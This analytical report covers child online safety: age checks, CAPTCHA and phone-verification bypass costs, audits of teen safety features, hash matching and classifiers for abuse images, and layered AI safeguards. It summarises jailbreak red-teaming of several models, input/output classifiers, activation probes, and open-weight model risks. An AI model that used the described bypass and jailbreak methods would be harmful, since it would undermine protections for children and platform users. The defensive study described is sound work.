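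It is less clear whether children are safer as a result. A YouGov poll reported in The Nightly's *Majority of teens still using social media despite Federal Government ban* found that after six months, online bullying was down 9 per cent and exposure to inappropriate and violent content was down 18 per cent. In the same poll, 51 per cent reported no change in their use of social media and 22 per cent reported an increase. Most children in the regulator's survey reported little or no change in their wellbeing. These surveys compare children before and after the law but don't include a similar group not subject to it, so changes of this size could have other causes.

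There are also some early signs of side effects. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent, and more children were using Pinterest, which the restrictions did not cover. A child who moves from a teenager's account to no account, or to one that lists an adult's age, loses the protective settings and may have no way to report anything.

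### Telling people from programs

Account checks also have to stop one person from opening thousands of accounts. A platform can calculate a risk score from the email address or phone number, the device, the network connection and the pace of the sign-up. It accepts sign-ups with low scores, blocks those with high scores and tests the rest. The test may be a code sent to a phone, or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

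Image puzzles meant to block bots no longer do so reliably. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer described a program that solved every image puzzle they took from a widely used Google test. Building that program took specialists, but in November 2025 the company Roundtable tried the same kind of test on three general-purpose AI agents that anybody could use. The best passed about 60 per cent of the time and the worst 28 per cent. Even the worst would need fewer than four tries on average to pass, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

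Phone checks work differently, by making each account cost money. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge published average prices from sellers who get round these checks in bulk. One verification cost about 10 US cents with a British number, 26 cents with an American one and nearly five dollars with a Japanese one. In the earlier example of a platform that locks accounts after five blocked attempts, the attacker needed 20 accounts for a 45 per cent chance of success. Verifying those accounts would cost about two dollars with British numbers and nearly a hundred with Japanese ones. A hundred dollars may put off a teenager but not a fraud ring. A spammer who needs a million accounts would have to pay about $100,000 even at the British price.

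The platform could make fake accounts much harder to create by requiring an identity document from everyone, but this would exclude people who have no papers or have a good reason to hide their name. Bot checks also do not stop real people with bad intentions. For example, a boy who posts a sexual deepfake of his classmate would pass all of these checks without lying.

### Safer settings for children

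Once a platform has an age for an account, it can set the defaults to match. A child's profile may start as private, with messages from strangers and some searches blocked. These defaults protect children who never open the settings menu, which is probably most of them. Meta reported in April 2025 that 97 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the built-in restrictions on Instagram's Teen Accounts. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show whether the restrictions prevented harm. It also doesn't show that the children liked the restrictions, since they need a parent's permission to loosen them.

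Researchers at the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint project of New York University and Northeastern University, tested whether such features work. i24NEWS reported in *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* that they ran the tests from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the nonprofit Heat Initiative. They published the results in June as *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, which the Social Science Research Council lists as the first independent audit of the child-safety tools that Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube advertise.

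The team went through the companies' public statements and picked out 86 features that apply directly to young users, leaving out parental controls. They then opened accounts with children's birth dates and others for adults aged 25 or over. According to Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, they checked whether a child using the app normally would come across each feature, whether a teenager could get round it, and whether an adult could get past the limits on contacting children. A feature passed only if it worked as the company described and a child could realistically find and use it.

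Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that only 35 of the 86 features passed. The researchers could not trigger nine of the other 51. They classed 34 as broken because they did not work or were trivial to get round, and 12 of those were also buried deep in the settings. The remaining eight worked but were too hard to find. The failure rate was 73 per cent on Snapchat, 66 per cent on Instagram, 55 per cent on YouTube and 50 per cent on TikTok.

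Some types of feature did much worse than others. All the anti-bullying tools on the four platforms failed. Two thirds of the tools against compulsive use failed, often because the reminder to stop came with a button to continue. Many search filters relied on fixed lists of blocked terms, which were easy to get around. TikTok's search suggested harmful terms to a test account registered to a minor.

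The companies mostly disputed the findings. A Meta spokesperson called the report "fundamentally flawed" and said it misrepresented Meta's features or gave no evidence. Meta also suggested that some "missing" features had never been triggered. TikTok said an internal review had confirmed that its features were working as intended. YouTube pointed to its parental controls, including time limits that children cannot dismiss. Snap objected that the researchers, unlike typical users, had deliberately tried to bypass protections.

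Meta's point about missing features is reasonable, but it covers only nine of them. Even if all nine worked, and the eight that were merely hard to find also counted as successes, 34 of the 86 would still be broken, or 40 per cent. Snap's objection is fair for a screen-time reminder but much weaker for limits on adults contacting children, because the adults those limits are meant to stop will try to get past them. Reporters for The New York Times repeated many of the tests. They found the same contact problem on Snapchat nearly a month after the researchers had told the company, according to *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026), The Star's reprint of their article. TikTok had by then removed the harmful search suggestions, but its feed still filled with videos promoting weight loss after a few searches about dieting.

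Some of the disagreement is about what "working" means. Instagram stopped unknown adults from starting a conversation with a child, but if the child wrote first, the adult could reply without restriction or warning. The researchers considered the protection compromised, while Meta said that a child who writes first wants to connect, so the feature works as intended. Both descriptions are accurate, but an adult who can persuade a child, perhaps in a game or another app, to send the first message will get past the protection.

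The test also counted a feature that nobody can find the same as one that lets strangers reach children, and it did not measure how many children came to harm, so its failure rates are not miss rates. A test by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, used a different method and reached a similar verdict. *Protection of minors on social media platforms* (2026) assessed Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube between March and June 2026 and concluded that all five violate the child-protection article of the EU's Digital Services Act.

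Some of the features that passed removed a risk without asking the child to do anything. Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private by default, and TikTok sends under-13s to a version with no search, comments or messages. Laura Edelson, who led the research, concludes that removing a risky function works better than putting safeguards around it. Other risks can remain, however. Strangers cannot message children on TikTok's version for under-13s, but *When Kids Mode Isn’t For Kids* (2025) found that 83 per cent of the videos on its main feed were not made for children, and that some were inappropriate.

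The largest companies may be moving away from this approach. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) describes a shift at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls. Those tools protect only the children whose parents set them up.

### Matching known images

An upload filter examines the file itself. Hash matching is the standard method for detecting CSAM that investigators already know about. The way it works makes it very reliable but also limits what it can detect.

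An ordinary computer hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Platforms therefore use a perceptual hash, which changes little when the picture changes little. PDQ, which Meta released for anyone to use in 2019, is a well-documented example:

1. The program shrinks the picture and discards the colour, so that size and file format make little difference.
2. It describes the broad pattern of light and dark as 256 binary digits. This string is the hash, and nobody can look at it and see the picture.
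3. It compares the hash with each hash on the list and counts the positions where the two differ. That count is the distance between them.
4. If the smallest distance is at or below a threshold, the program reports a match. Meta's documentation suggests a threshold of 31.

Suppose somebody shrinks a listed picture and uploads it. The two hashes might differ in 10 places out of 256, which is well under the threshold, so the platform blocks the upload. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 places, as two rows of 256 coin tosses would. For coin tosses the standard deviation is 8, so a distance of 31 would be about twelve standard deviations below the average, which practically never happens by chance. Hashes of real pictures are less random than coin tosses, and two very plain pictures can have similar hashes, which is one reason not to set the threshold too high. A higher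 threshold would, however, catch more of the heavily edited copies.

The program checks whether a picture resembles one on a list, without identifying what the picture shows. It therefore depends on the people who compile the list, including victims who submit hashes of their own images. If they list a harmless picture by mistake, every platform that uses the list will block it.

A newly generated picture may look very much like known abuse material to a person, but its pattern of light and dark will probably differ from every pattern on the filter's list as much as a holiday photograph's would, so the filter lets it through.

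Suppose people upload 1,000 illegal images, of which 900 are copies of listed ones, and the filter catches 95 per cent of the copies. It misses 45 copies and all 100 new images, so its miss rate is 14.5 per cent. If AI tools then add another 1,000 new images, the filter still catches 95 per cent of the copies, but it misses 1,145 of the 2,000 images, or 57 per cent.

### Images nobody has seen before

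The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds CSAM and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It placed about two thirds of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. These counts depend partly on where its analysts look, so they don't estimate how much exists, but better searching is very unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

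The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports from American platforms. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, and from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had filed the vast majority of the 2025 reports after comparing data collected for training AI models with lists of known material. Much of the 2025 increase therefore came from old images that hash matching had found. It is weak evidence of how many new images people were generating, although many people took it as a count of AI-generated images.

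For new images, a platform needs a classifier that can detect whether the picture is sexual and whether the person in it is a child. Estimating age is as hard here as it is at sign-up. Face-estimation systems in the Australian trial were wrong by about three years on average for 15-year-olds, even though those children were looking into a camera. A classifier may do well with pictures of small children but still struggle to distinguish a girl of 16 from a woman of 19.

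In the invented example, suppose a classifier catches 80 per cent of the 1,145 images that got past hash matching. That leaves 229, and the combined miss rate of the two layers falls from 57 to about 11 per cent. If people upload 10 million harmless pictures in the same period and the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 2,000, it produces 5,000 false alarms and 916 correct ones. Somebody has to look at every flagged image, including family beach photographs, because a classifier's score is much weaker evidence than a match with a picture an investigator has already examined.

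These classifiers are also hard to build and check. Possessing the material is a crime in most countries, so few organisations can lawfully train a model on it, and outside researchers can rarely test one. A model trained on photographs may do worse on generated images, which keep changing as new tools appear. Adding a confirmed image to the hash list also helps less when people can generate new images instead of sharing that one.

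A false alarm can do serious damage too. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's systems flagged the photographs as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. He lost his email, phone number and years of family photographs, as Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022.

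## Safeguards in AI services, and models without them

The company that runs an AI image tool can act earlier than any upload filter because it receives the request before the picture exists. Chatbot companies can do the same with scam messages and threats. The large services put several layers of safeguards around the model, and work on some of them starts long before anyone types a request.

### Six layers around one request

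Imagine a man who wants to trick bank customers out of their passcodes and asks a chatbot to write the text messages.

The first layer is filtering the training data. AI models learn from huge collections of text and images, and a developer can remove dangerous material before training. No other layer limits what the model learns, so this one still helps if every later check fails. A model trained without instructions for growing a dangerous virus will have trouble providing them. But filtering does little to stop the man with the bank messages, since any model that can write a polite notice can also write a false one.

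The next safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. Developers reward it for answers that human raters prefer, and train it to resist known tricks. The model processes the whole conversation, so it can refuse the fraudster and still help a bank employee who is writing a warning about fraud. But it can't check whether a user who claims to be a bank employee really is one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, cites research in which chatbots were more likely to do harmful things in languages that were rare in their training data.

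An input classifier is a separate model that reads the request and scores it. It doesn't need to be helpful, and the company can retrain it without changing the main model. It can also stop a request before the main model uses any computing power on it. Its weakness is that it scores the request before there is an answer to check.

The fourth layer monitors the model's internal activity. While a model works out an answer, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that turns those numbers into a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Because the probe measures how the model has processed the text, it can detect meaning that the wording hides. These methods are new, and Bengio and colleagues say that those for detecting deception by the model are not yet robust.

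The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence. This catches harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. It may not help with the bank messages, because a fake notice can be worded exactly like a real one.

The classifiers and the probe check one conversation at a time. Only the account's history shows that the man asked for 300 messages naming eleven banks in one evening. The company can then slow him down, close his account or, in serious cases, tell the police. Such monitoring can also flag safety researchers, whose work looks a lot like misuse, and the man can get around it by opening another account.

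Nobody at the AI company can see what a scammer does with the messages once he has them. From then on, stopping him is up to phone networks and banks.

### What Anthropic's classifiers stop, and what they cost

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published unusually detailed measurements of some of these layers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The researchers start from a written list of rules, the constitution, which allows the model to explain school chemistry, for example, but not how to obtain restricted chemicals. A language model writes many examples of allowed and forbidden content, and the researchers train the classifiers on these examples and on translations and rewordings of them. To cover a new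 danger, they edit the rules and generate new examples.

The researchers tested the classifiers against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

The researchers ran two tests, each on a different version. For the first, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000. They estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but nobody got all ten forbidden questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One entry seemed to have done so, but the classifier had flagged the answer, and a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) through afterwards. The prototype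 refused considerably more requests than later versions do.

The second test was automated and used a version meant for everyday service. Adding classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts the model refused from 14 per cent to more than 95 per cent. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the service took 23.7 per cent more computing. These are good results, but the people who kept adapting their attempts had worked against the other version.

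Later tests had worse results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers seeking prizes found 13 serious weaknesses in a system of the same design. A weakness counted as serious if it made the system answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and finding one of those took 27 hours on average.

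Part of the problem was that each classifier checked only half of the exchange, and an answer can look harmless without the question. The researchers therefore built a classifier that checks both together. It needed a lot of compute, so they added a lighter classifier to screen exchanges first and pass on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, a probe does this screening. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

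| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Refusals in ordinary use | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, full one second | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, full classifier second | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

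(The older design refused less here than in 2025 because the researchers were using their own later build of it, with different settings.)

The clearest gain is the lower cost. A probe needs almost no extra computing, because it uses numbers the model has already produced. If the older design added about a quarter to the cost of running the service, as in 2025, the new one would add roughly 1 per cent, which is low enough for the safeguard to run on every conversation.

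False refusals matter just as much for everyday use. In ten million harmless requests, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate means 38,000 more refusals. A rate of 0.05 per cent would mean about 5,000 refusals, or fewer, since some of the refusals counted in that rate must have been correct.

It is less certain that the new system is harder to break. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious weaknesses. Even with independent attempts, testers would find one or none by luck about 12 per cent of the time if nothing had improved. A better reason for confidence is that the probe's errors and the full classifier's errors are more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers, and that combining the two worked better on a fixed set of old attacks.

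Nobody in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nobody in the programme found one for the version with two ordinary classifiers either, but outside experts broke that version with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's record is therefore good evidence that it resists prize hunters, but weaker evidence that it resists the best-equipped attackers. The rate of one weakness in 198,000 attempts also understates the practical risk, because once somebody finds a jailbreak, others can reuse it until the company closes it.

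### Comparing four companies

Anthropic was testing its own products. Timm and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, put four companies' models through the same test in July 2026. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, in 1,500 ways. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500.

The test set had 72 requests in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried every combination on a small sample and ran only the successful ones on the full set. Automated graders checked whether an answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details the researchers were looking for. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded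 on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The difference between the two pairs is far too large to be chance. The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost. Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological weaknesses that the tester's combinations had exposed in Grok 4.3, but in each of the other four fields it had about as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3, or more.

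Finding no working jailbreaks in a test does not prove that there are none. There are more than 100 million possible combinations. If one in 1,000 worked, there would be more than 100,000 working jailbreaks, but a random test of 1,000 combinations would miss them all 37 per cent of the time. The tester's choices make such a miss less likely, because they succeeded far more often than random ones on the two weaker models. But the researchers left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, which they expect to work better against the most robust models.

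The graders were also strict. People checked 600 answers and found that the graders had missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76 per cent, barely enough to count. In biology the graders missed a third, so even a perfect jailbreak might not count. The misses are probably concentrated among borderline answers, which would make the problem smaller, but the counts in the table are still more likely to be too low than too high.

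FAR.AI has turned the test into a proposed Minimal Standard. The standard requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop any known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably getting usable help in the five fields. The bar is deliberately low, and the researchers say a model that passes may still be insecure. They argue that failing shows neglect, because several companies already use publicly described defences that would be enough. They recommend checking the model's written reasoning and activations as well as its inputs and outputs, so that one check can catch what another misses.

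In a broader review of evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures for prompt injection (attacks through hidden instructions). For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over time but remained relatively high. They also cite a project that crowdsourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

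Nearly all of these measurements concern weapons and cyberattacks. Most harm on social platforms is of other kinds, such as scams, harassment and deepfakes. Companies have published much less about how well their models refuse to help with these, so the miss rates are mostly unknown. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks put less emphasis on sexual images made without consent. Timm and colleagues suspect that a company whose safeguards fail where it has tried hardest is probably vulnerable elsewhere too. That is plausible, though some other harms may be easier to recognise than a dangerous question about virology.

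### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens is a version of OpenAI's chatbot with extra protections for young people. Common Sense Media, an American group that assesses media for families, published a test of it on 7 October 2026 and rated it an "unacceptable risk" to children. The group wants OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it is safe and suitable for teenagers.

AsiaOne's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that some features worked. For example, the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play. But the alerts meant to tell parents when a child may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder did not work as intended, and neither did the support for teenagers in a crisis. The chatbot also still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person, although OpenAI had promised that it would not suggest it had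 feelings for them.

OpenAI replied that the testers may have done most of their work before the parental controls had finished activating, which would make the findings inaccurate. If so, the missing alerts are weak evidence about how the controls work once active. The delay would still matter to a parent who turns them on during a bad week and assumes they work immediately. The objection is less convincing for the finding about friendly tone, if that protection is supposed to apply to every teenager regardless of parental settings. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses, so its verdict is hard to dismiss as hostile.

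The news report gives no failure rates, so it is unclear whether the alerts failed once or nearly always. But the test illustrates that a refusal is only part of the protection a teenager needs. A chatbot can refuse to discuss methods of self-harm and still leave a child alone with the problem if the alert never reaches a parent. This safety net needs testing from start to finish, including whether the parent receives the alert and understands what to do.

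### When anyone can download the model

Most of these layers belong to the company that runs the service. With an open-weight model, the user has the weights (the numbers training produced), so no company reads the request or the answer, and there is no account to close. The user could install a filter or a probe, but somebody planning harm has no reason to. Downloading the model works like a common-cause failure because one step removes four of the six layers.

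The other two come with the model. Further training can undo refusal training fairly easily. People share altered versions, so someone with a popular but risky model may not have to do this themselves. Developers can publish a safer update, but they can't make anyone install it or recall the copies already in use. Hosting sites can take down versions made for harmful purposes, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users but not for motivated ones.

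The same freedom makes these models useful. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and researchers can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Safety work also depends on them. Timm and colleagues used open-weight models to rate their dangerous test requests because commercial models often refused. They also wrote many of the requests with a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which shows the risk as well as the benefit.

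### Removing knowledge instead of adding refusals

If protection can only be built into the model itself, the obvious place to start is the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data with and without texts containing knowledge related to biological weapons.

The filter first looked for listed terms such as "pathogen". The strictest version removed every document with at least two of them, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version passed some flagged documents to a classifier, which could put harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

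The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but much worse on questions about harmless facts related to weapons, which were used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. In one format, which required judging each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier protections, added after the main training, usually failed within several hundred. Ordinary retraining on harmless text did not restore the knowledge. This matters because businesses often retrain open-weight models for their own purposes and can unintentionally weaken protections added after the main training.

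Even if filtering keeps a model from learning a fact, the model can still use that fact when somebody puts a document containing it into the conversation. The researchers therefore added circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous topics disrupt its internal processing. Models with circuit-breaking failed to answer the dangerous questions even when the answer was in the conversation. Combining the two methods also gave better protection than filtering alone against prompts that contained example answers and against direct interference with the model's activations.

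Filtering and circuit-breaking, whether used alone or together, failed against someone who both retrained the model and gave it the documents. Circuit-breaking had covered filtering's weakness against supplied documents, but retraining made circuit-breaking less effective.

How much protection remains depends on what an attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues say themselves that 10,000 steps is a modest amount of training. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. Good training material may be harder to get. The dataset and test questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise. An attacker who already has the right documents could simply read them, so the model's help may be worth less. But the models tested were small and less capable than the best ones, and multiple-choice questions are a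 limited test of what somebody could do with a larger model.

The method has a more basic limit against everyday online harm. The researchers cite other studies in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but does little against general tendencies. A model needs no rare facts to write a threatening message or a fake invoice. Filtering may work better for image generators, because a developer can leave nude pictures out of the training data and so make the model less useful for sexual deepfakes. Somebody with enough such pictures might still train the ability back in.

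### How soon open models catch up

Filters on a company's best model restrict access to its capabilities only until somebody releases an equally capable model without filters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match the best closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

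An index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests gives a similar result. By this index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Using 2025 data from the same index, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at just under a year. General test scores are only a rough guide to how useful a model is for a particular crime, but both measures suggest that the safeguards on a leading service delay access to a new ability by months rather than years.

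The delay also protects people only from new abilities. If a fraudster can get good enough scam messages from a model released two years ago, it doesn't matter how far that model is behind the best one.

### Adapting, or restricting releases

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe that restricting an AI ability becomes harder as more developers acquire it, and that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. They therefore want society to adapt as well, by which they mean reducing the harm that a given ability does once it has spread to a given extent.

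They divide adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. With the bank messages, a credible threat of prosecution might deter the man. A bank can defend its customers by delaying large payments to new recipients, and remedy the loss by refunding people who paid. These measures don't depend on which model wrote the messages, or on whether any AI was involved. In the earlier formula for total harm, open-weight models remove some of the guardrails that keep the miss rate down, and adaptation tries to compensate with fewer attempts, other guardrails, faster containment and better repair.

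Supporters of restricting releases reply that this takes too long, because banks have to change their systems, police need training, and legislators have to agree. Three months after Australia's age limit took effect, half of the children who still had accounts had not yet faced an age check. The best closed models' lead over open ones is also about three months. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most of these measures work for AI. They also expect too little investment, because the benefits are spread so widely that no single organisation has enough reason to pay.

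Their other objection is that some harm can't be repaired. A bank can refund money, but nobody can make a girl's classmates forget a sexual image of her, and no remedy helps someone who has died. Since a release can't be undone, they would put the burden on the developer before the model is released. Bengio and colleagues say that to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should assess the risks of open weights before releasing them, including what people could do after removing the safeguards. A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group that looks for problems.

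Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as an addition to such limits, so the two sides disagree more about how much restrictions can achieve than about whether to do both. One difficulty is deciding what to compare a new model with. Many small increases in capability can add up to a large one, as Bengio and colleagues warn, even if each release seemed acceptable because the model added little to what existing models could do.

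Restrictions also work only if most leading developers follow them. By Raschka's figures, if American companies stopped releasing open-weight models altogether, the best remaining one would still be 93 days behind. If Chinese developers stopped instead, the gap would grow to 177 days, provided that nobody else took their place. The extra twelve weeks could help with fixing a known software flaw but would leave very little time to train a police force.

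The case for restricting open-weight releases is therefore strongest for dangerous abilities that no open-weight model has yet, especially where one success could kill many people. It is much weaker for sexual deepfakes and scam messages, because people already have tools for making them on their own computers. Restricting new releases could keep those tools from getting better or easier to use, but it can't remove the copies people already have, so platforms, banks and phone companies have to deal with the images and messages those tools produce.

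## Finding harm that got past the filters

When somebody makes a harmful picture on their own computer, the upload filter is the first platform control that can catch it. If the filter misses it, the picture joins millions of harmless posts. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) draws on two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. It reports that human moderators generally see only what a classifier or a user has already flagged, so a harmful post that neither flags stays up.

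Platforms have six main ways of noticing it.

| Method | What triggers it | Who reviews the case | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Somebody who sees the post reports it | Moderators | Harm in groups where nobody objects |
| Trusted flaggers | An expert organisation finds the post or hears about it from a victim | Moderators, ahead of other reports | Subjects and languages that no such organisation covers |
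| Classifiers run on live posts | A new model, a longer hash list or a sudden rise in views | Moderators, or nobody in clear cases such as spam | Posts that the upload filter also misread |
| Links between accounts | A device, phone number or payment card shared with a banned account | Investigators | People who start again with new equipment |
| Behaviour over time | An unusual pattern of contacts, blocks or payments | Investigators | Patient abusers with few victims |
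| Signals from other companies | A match with a username, email address or hash that another company has shared | The receiving company's own safety team | Abuse on services outside the scheme |

### Reports from users and expert organisations

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* explains that British law requires platforms to let users report illegal content easily and to take appropriate action on complaints. Whether anybody reports a post depends heavily on how many people see it. Suppose 1 viewer in 1,000 reports a certain kind of harmful post (an invented figure). A public post with 5,000 viewers then has a 99 per cent chance of at least one report, while a picture in a group chat of 20 pupils has a 2 per cent chance. The real chance in the group is probably lower, because its members are often friends of whoever posted the picture.

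Reports have a big advantage over software because people often know things the picture doesn't show. A classifier may mistake a girl in a deepfake for an adult, but her classmates know how old she is and that she never posed for it.

Young people also tell chatbots about things they may never report. Safer by Thorn's *AI, emerging harms, and online safety* (2026) summarises Thorn's survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17. Thorn is a nonprofit that builds tools for detecting child sexual abuse. Thirty per cent had turned to AI after something confusing or upsetting happened to them or somebody else. After an online sexual interaction, 15 per cent asked a chatbot or AI companion for advice. A good answer might persuade a child to talk to an adult, but the company running the platform where the incident happened won't find out about it unless somebody tells them.

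Expert organisations make up for some of the missing reports. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators can name an organisation a trusted flagger if it has the expertise and is independent of the platforms. Platforms must then deal with its reports first. A charity that searches for abuse material every day will recognise things that ordinary users don't. But a few organisations can look at only a tiny part of what people post, and one that specialises in Arabic terrorist propaganda is unlikely to come across investment fraud in Polish.

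All these reports go into a queue, and Ofcom found that platforms commonly use algorithms to decide its order. A platform that puts the most popular posts first may protect thousands of people from something fairly mild while a picture of one child, seen by 20 people, stays in the queue.

### Searching posts that are already live

Checking a post again after a classifier has passed it can still find harm. The company may have trained a better model since the upload, or added the picture's hash to its list after finding a copy elsewhere. It can also use a lower threshold the second time if a flag only sends the post to a moderator. Suppose the upload filter blocks pictures that score above 0.95, and the deepfake scored 0.93. A later search that sends everything above 0.7 to a moderator would find it.

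If the model misread the picture completely and gave it 0.1, running the same model again won't help, but one classmate's report might.

A lower threshold also means more work for human moderators. Thorn says the volume of abusive material and messages far exceeds what they could ever review. Google therefore offers other organisations a classifier that helps them decide which previously unseen images to review first.

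### When every message is new

AI most weakens the methods that examine content, because an abuser can use it to generate every message or picture from scratch. Abusers can't change their behaviour as easily, because it follows from what they want.

A man who wants sexual pictures from teenage girls might have a chatbot write each girl a different opening message based on her profile, with nothing objectionable in any of them. In one week he might contact 200 people, 190 of them girls under 16. None of them has a friend in common with him, 40 block him, and he asks nearly everyone who answers to continue in another app. Every message passes the filters, but very few honest accounts behave this way. Software can combine these signs into a score and send the highest-scoring accounts to an investigator. The investigator is necessary because a youth football coach may also write to dozens of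 teenagers.

Moderators who look at one message at a time will miss abuse that develops over months. Safer by Thorn warns that sexualised contact may develop along a pathway and then appear as "one single isolated violation". A man might compliment a girl in March, move her to a private chat in April, ask for a picture in May and threaten her in June. If she reports the threat, the moderator may see only one nasty message and suspend him for a week. If the moderator could also see the account's history and earlier reports from other girls, the case would look much more serious.

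This warning comes from a webinar about the youth survey. About one in four respondents reported some kind of online sexual interaction in 2025. For some it was exploration with people they trusted, while others described pressure, threats or the sharing of images without consent. The survey did not measure how often moderators miss a pattern, and Thorn has an interest in the answer because it offers detection software to platforms. But the warning fits the process Ofcom describes, in which each review usually covers a single post.

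Abusers can try to look normal, but this takes more work. A fraudster who has to approach 10,000 people to find ten victims must open and verify 100 accounts to keep to 100 approaches per account. Running them all from one phone or paying for them with one card also links them, so an investigator who finds one can find the rest. But innocent users can be linked in similar ways. Brothers share a tablet, and hundreds of pupils share a school's internet connection, so a shared network address on its own is weak evidence.

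AI may weaken behavioural detection too. An AI agent could run 100 accounts and post holiday pictures for months before it approaches anyone. An adult who grooms only one child may look like a friend. Many children also give false ages, which can hide the most telling sign. If a man messages girls whose accounts say they are 19, he appears to be writing to adults. Companies publish very few error rates for this kind of detection, so it is hard to tell how much these problems matter in practice.

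### Sharing signals between companies

An abuser may meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and demand money through a payment service, so each company sees only part of the abuse. In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse, started a programme called Lantern to let companies share what they find.

When a company in Lantern catches somebody breaking its child-safety rules, it can share a signal, such as an email address, a username, an image hash or a coded phrase. Other members look for it on their own services and investigate any match under their own rules. During the pilot, the file-storage company Mega shared web addresses it had removed for breaking its rules. Meta used them to start a wider investigation and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts.

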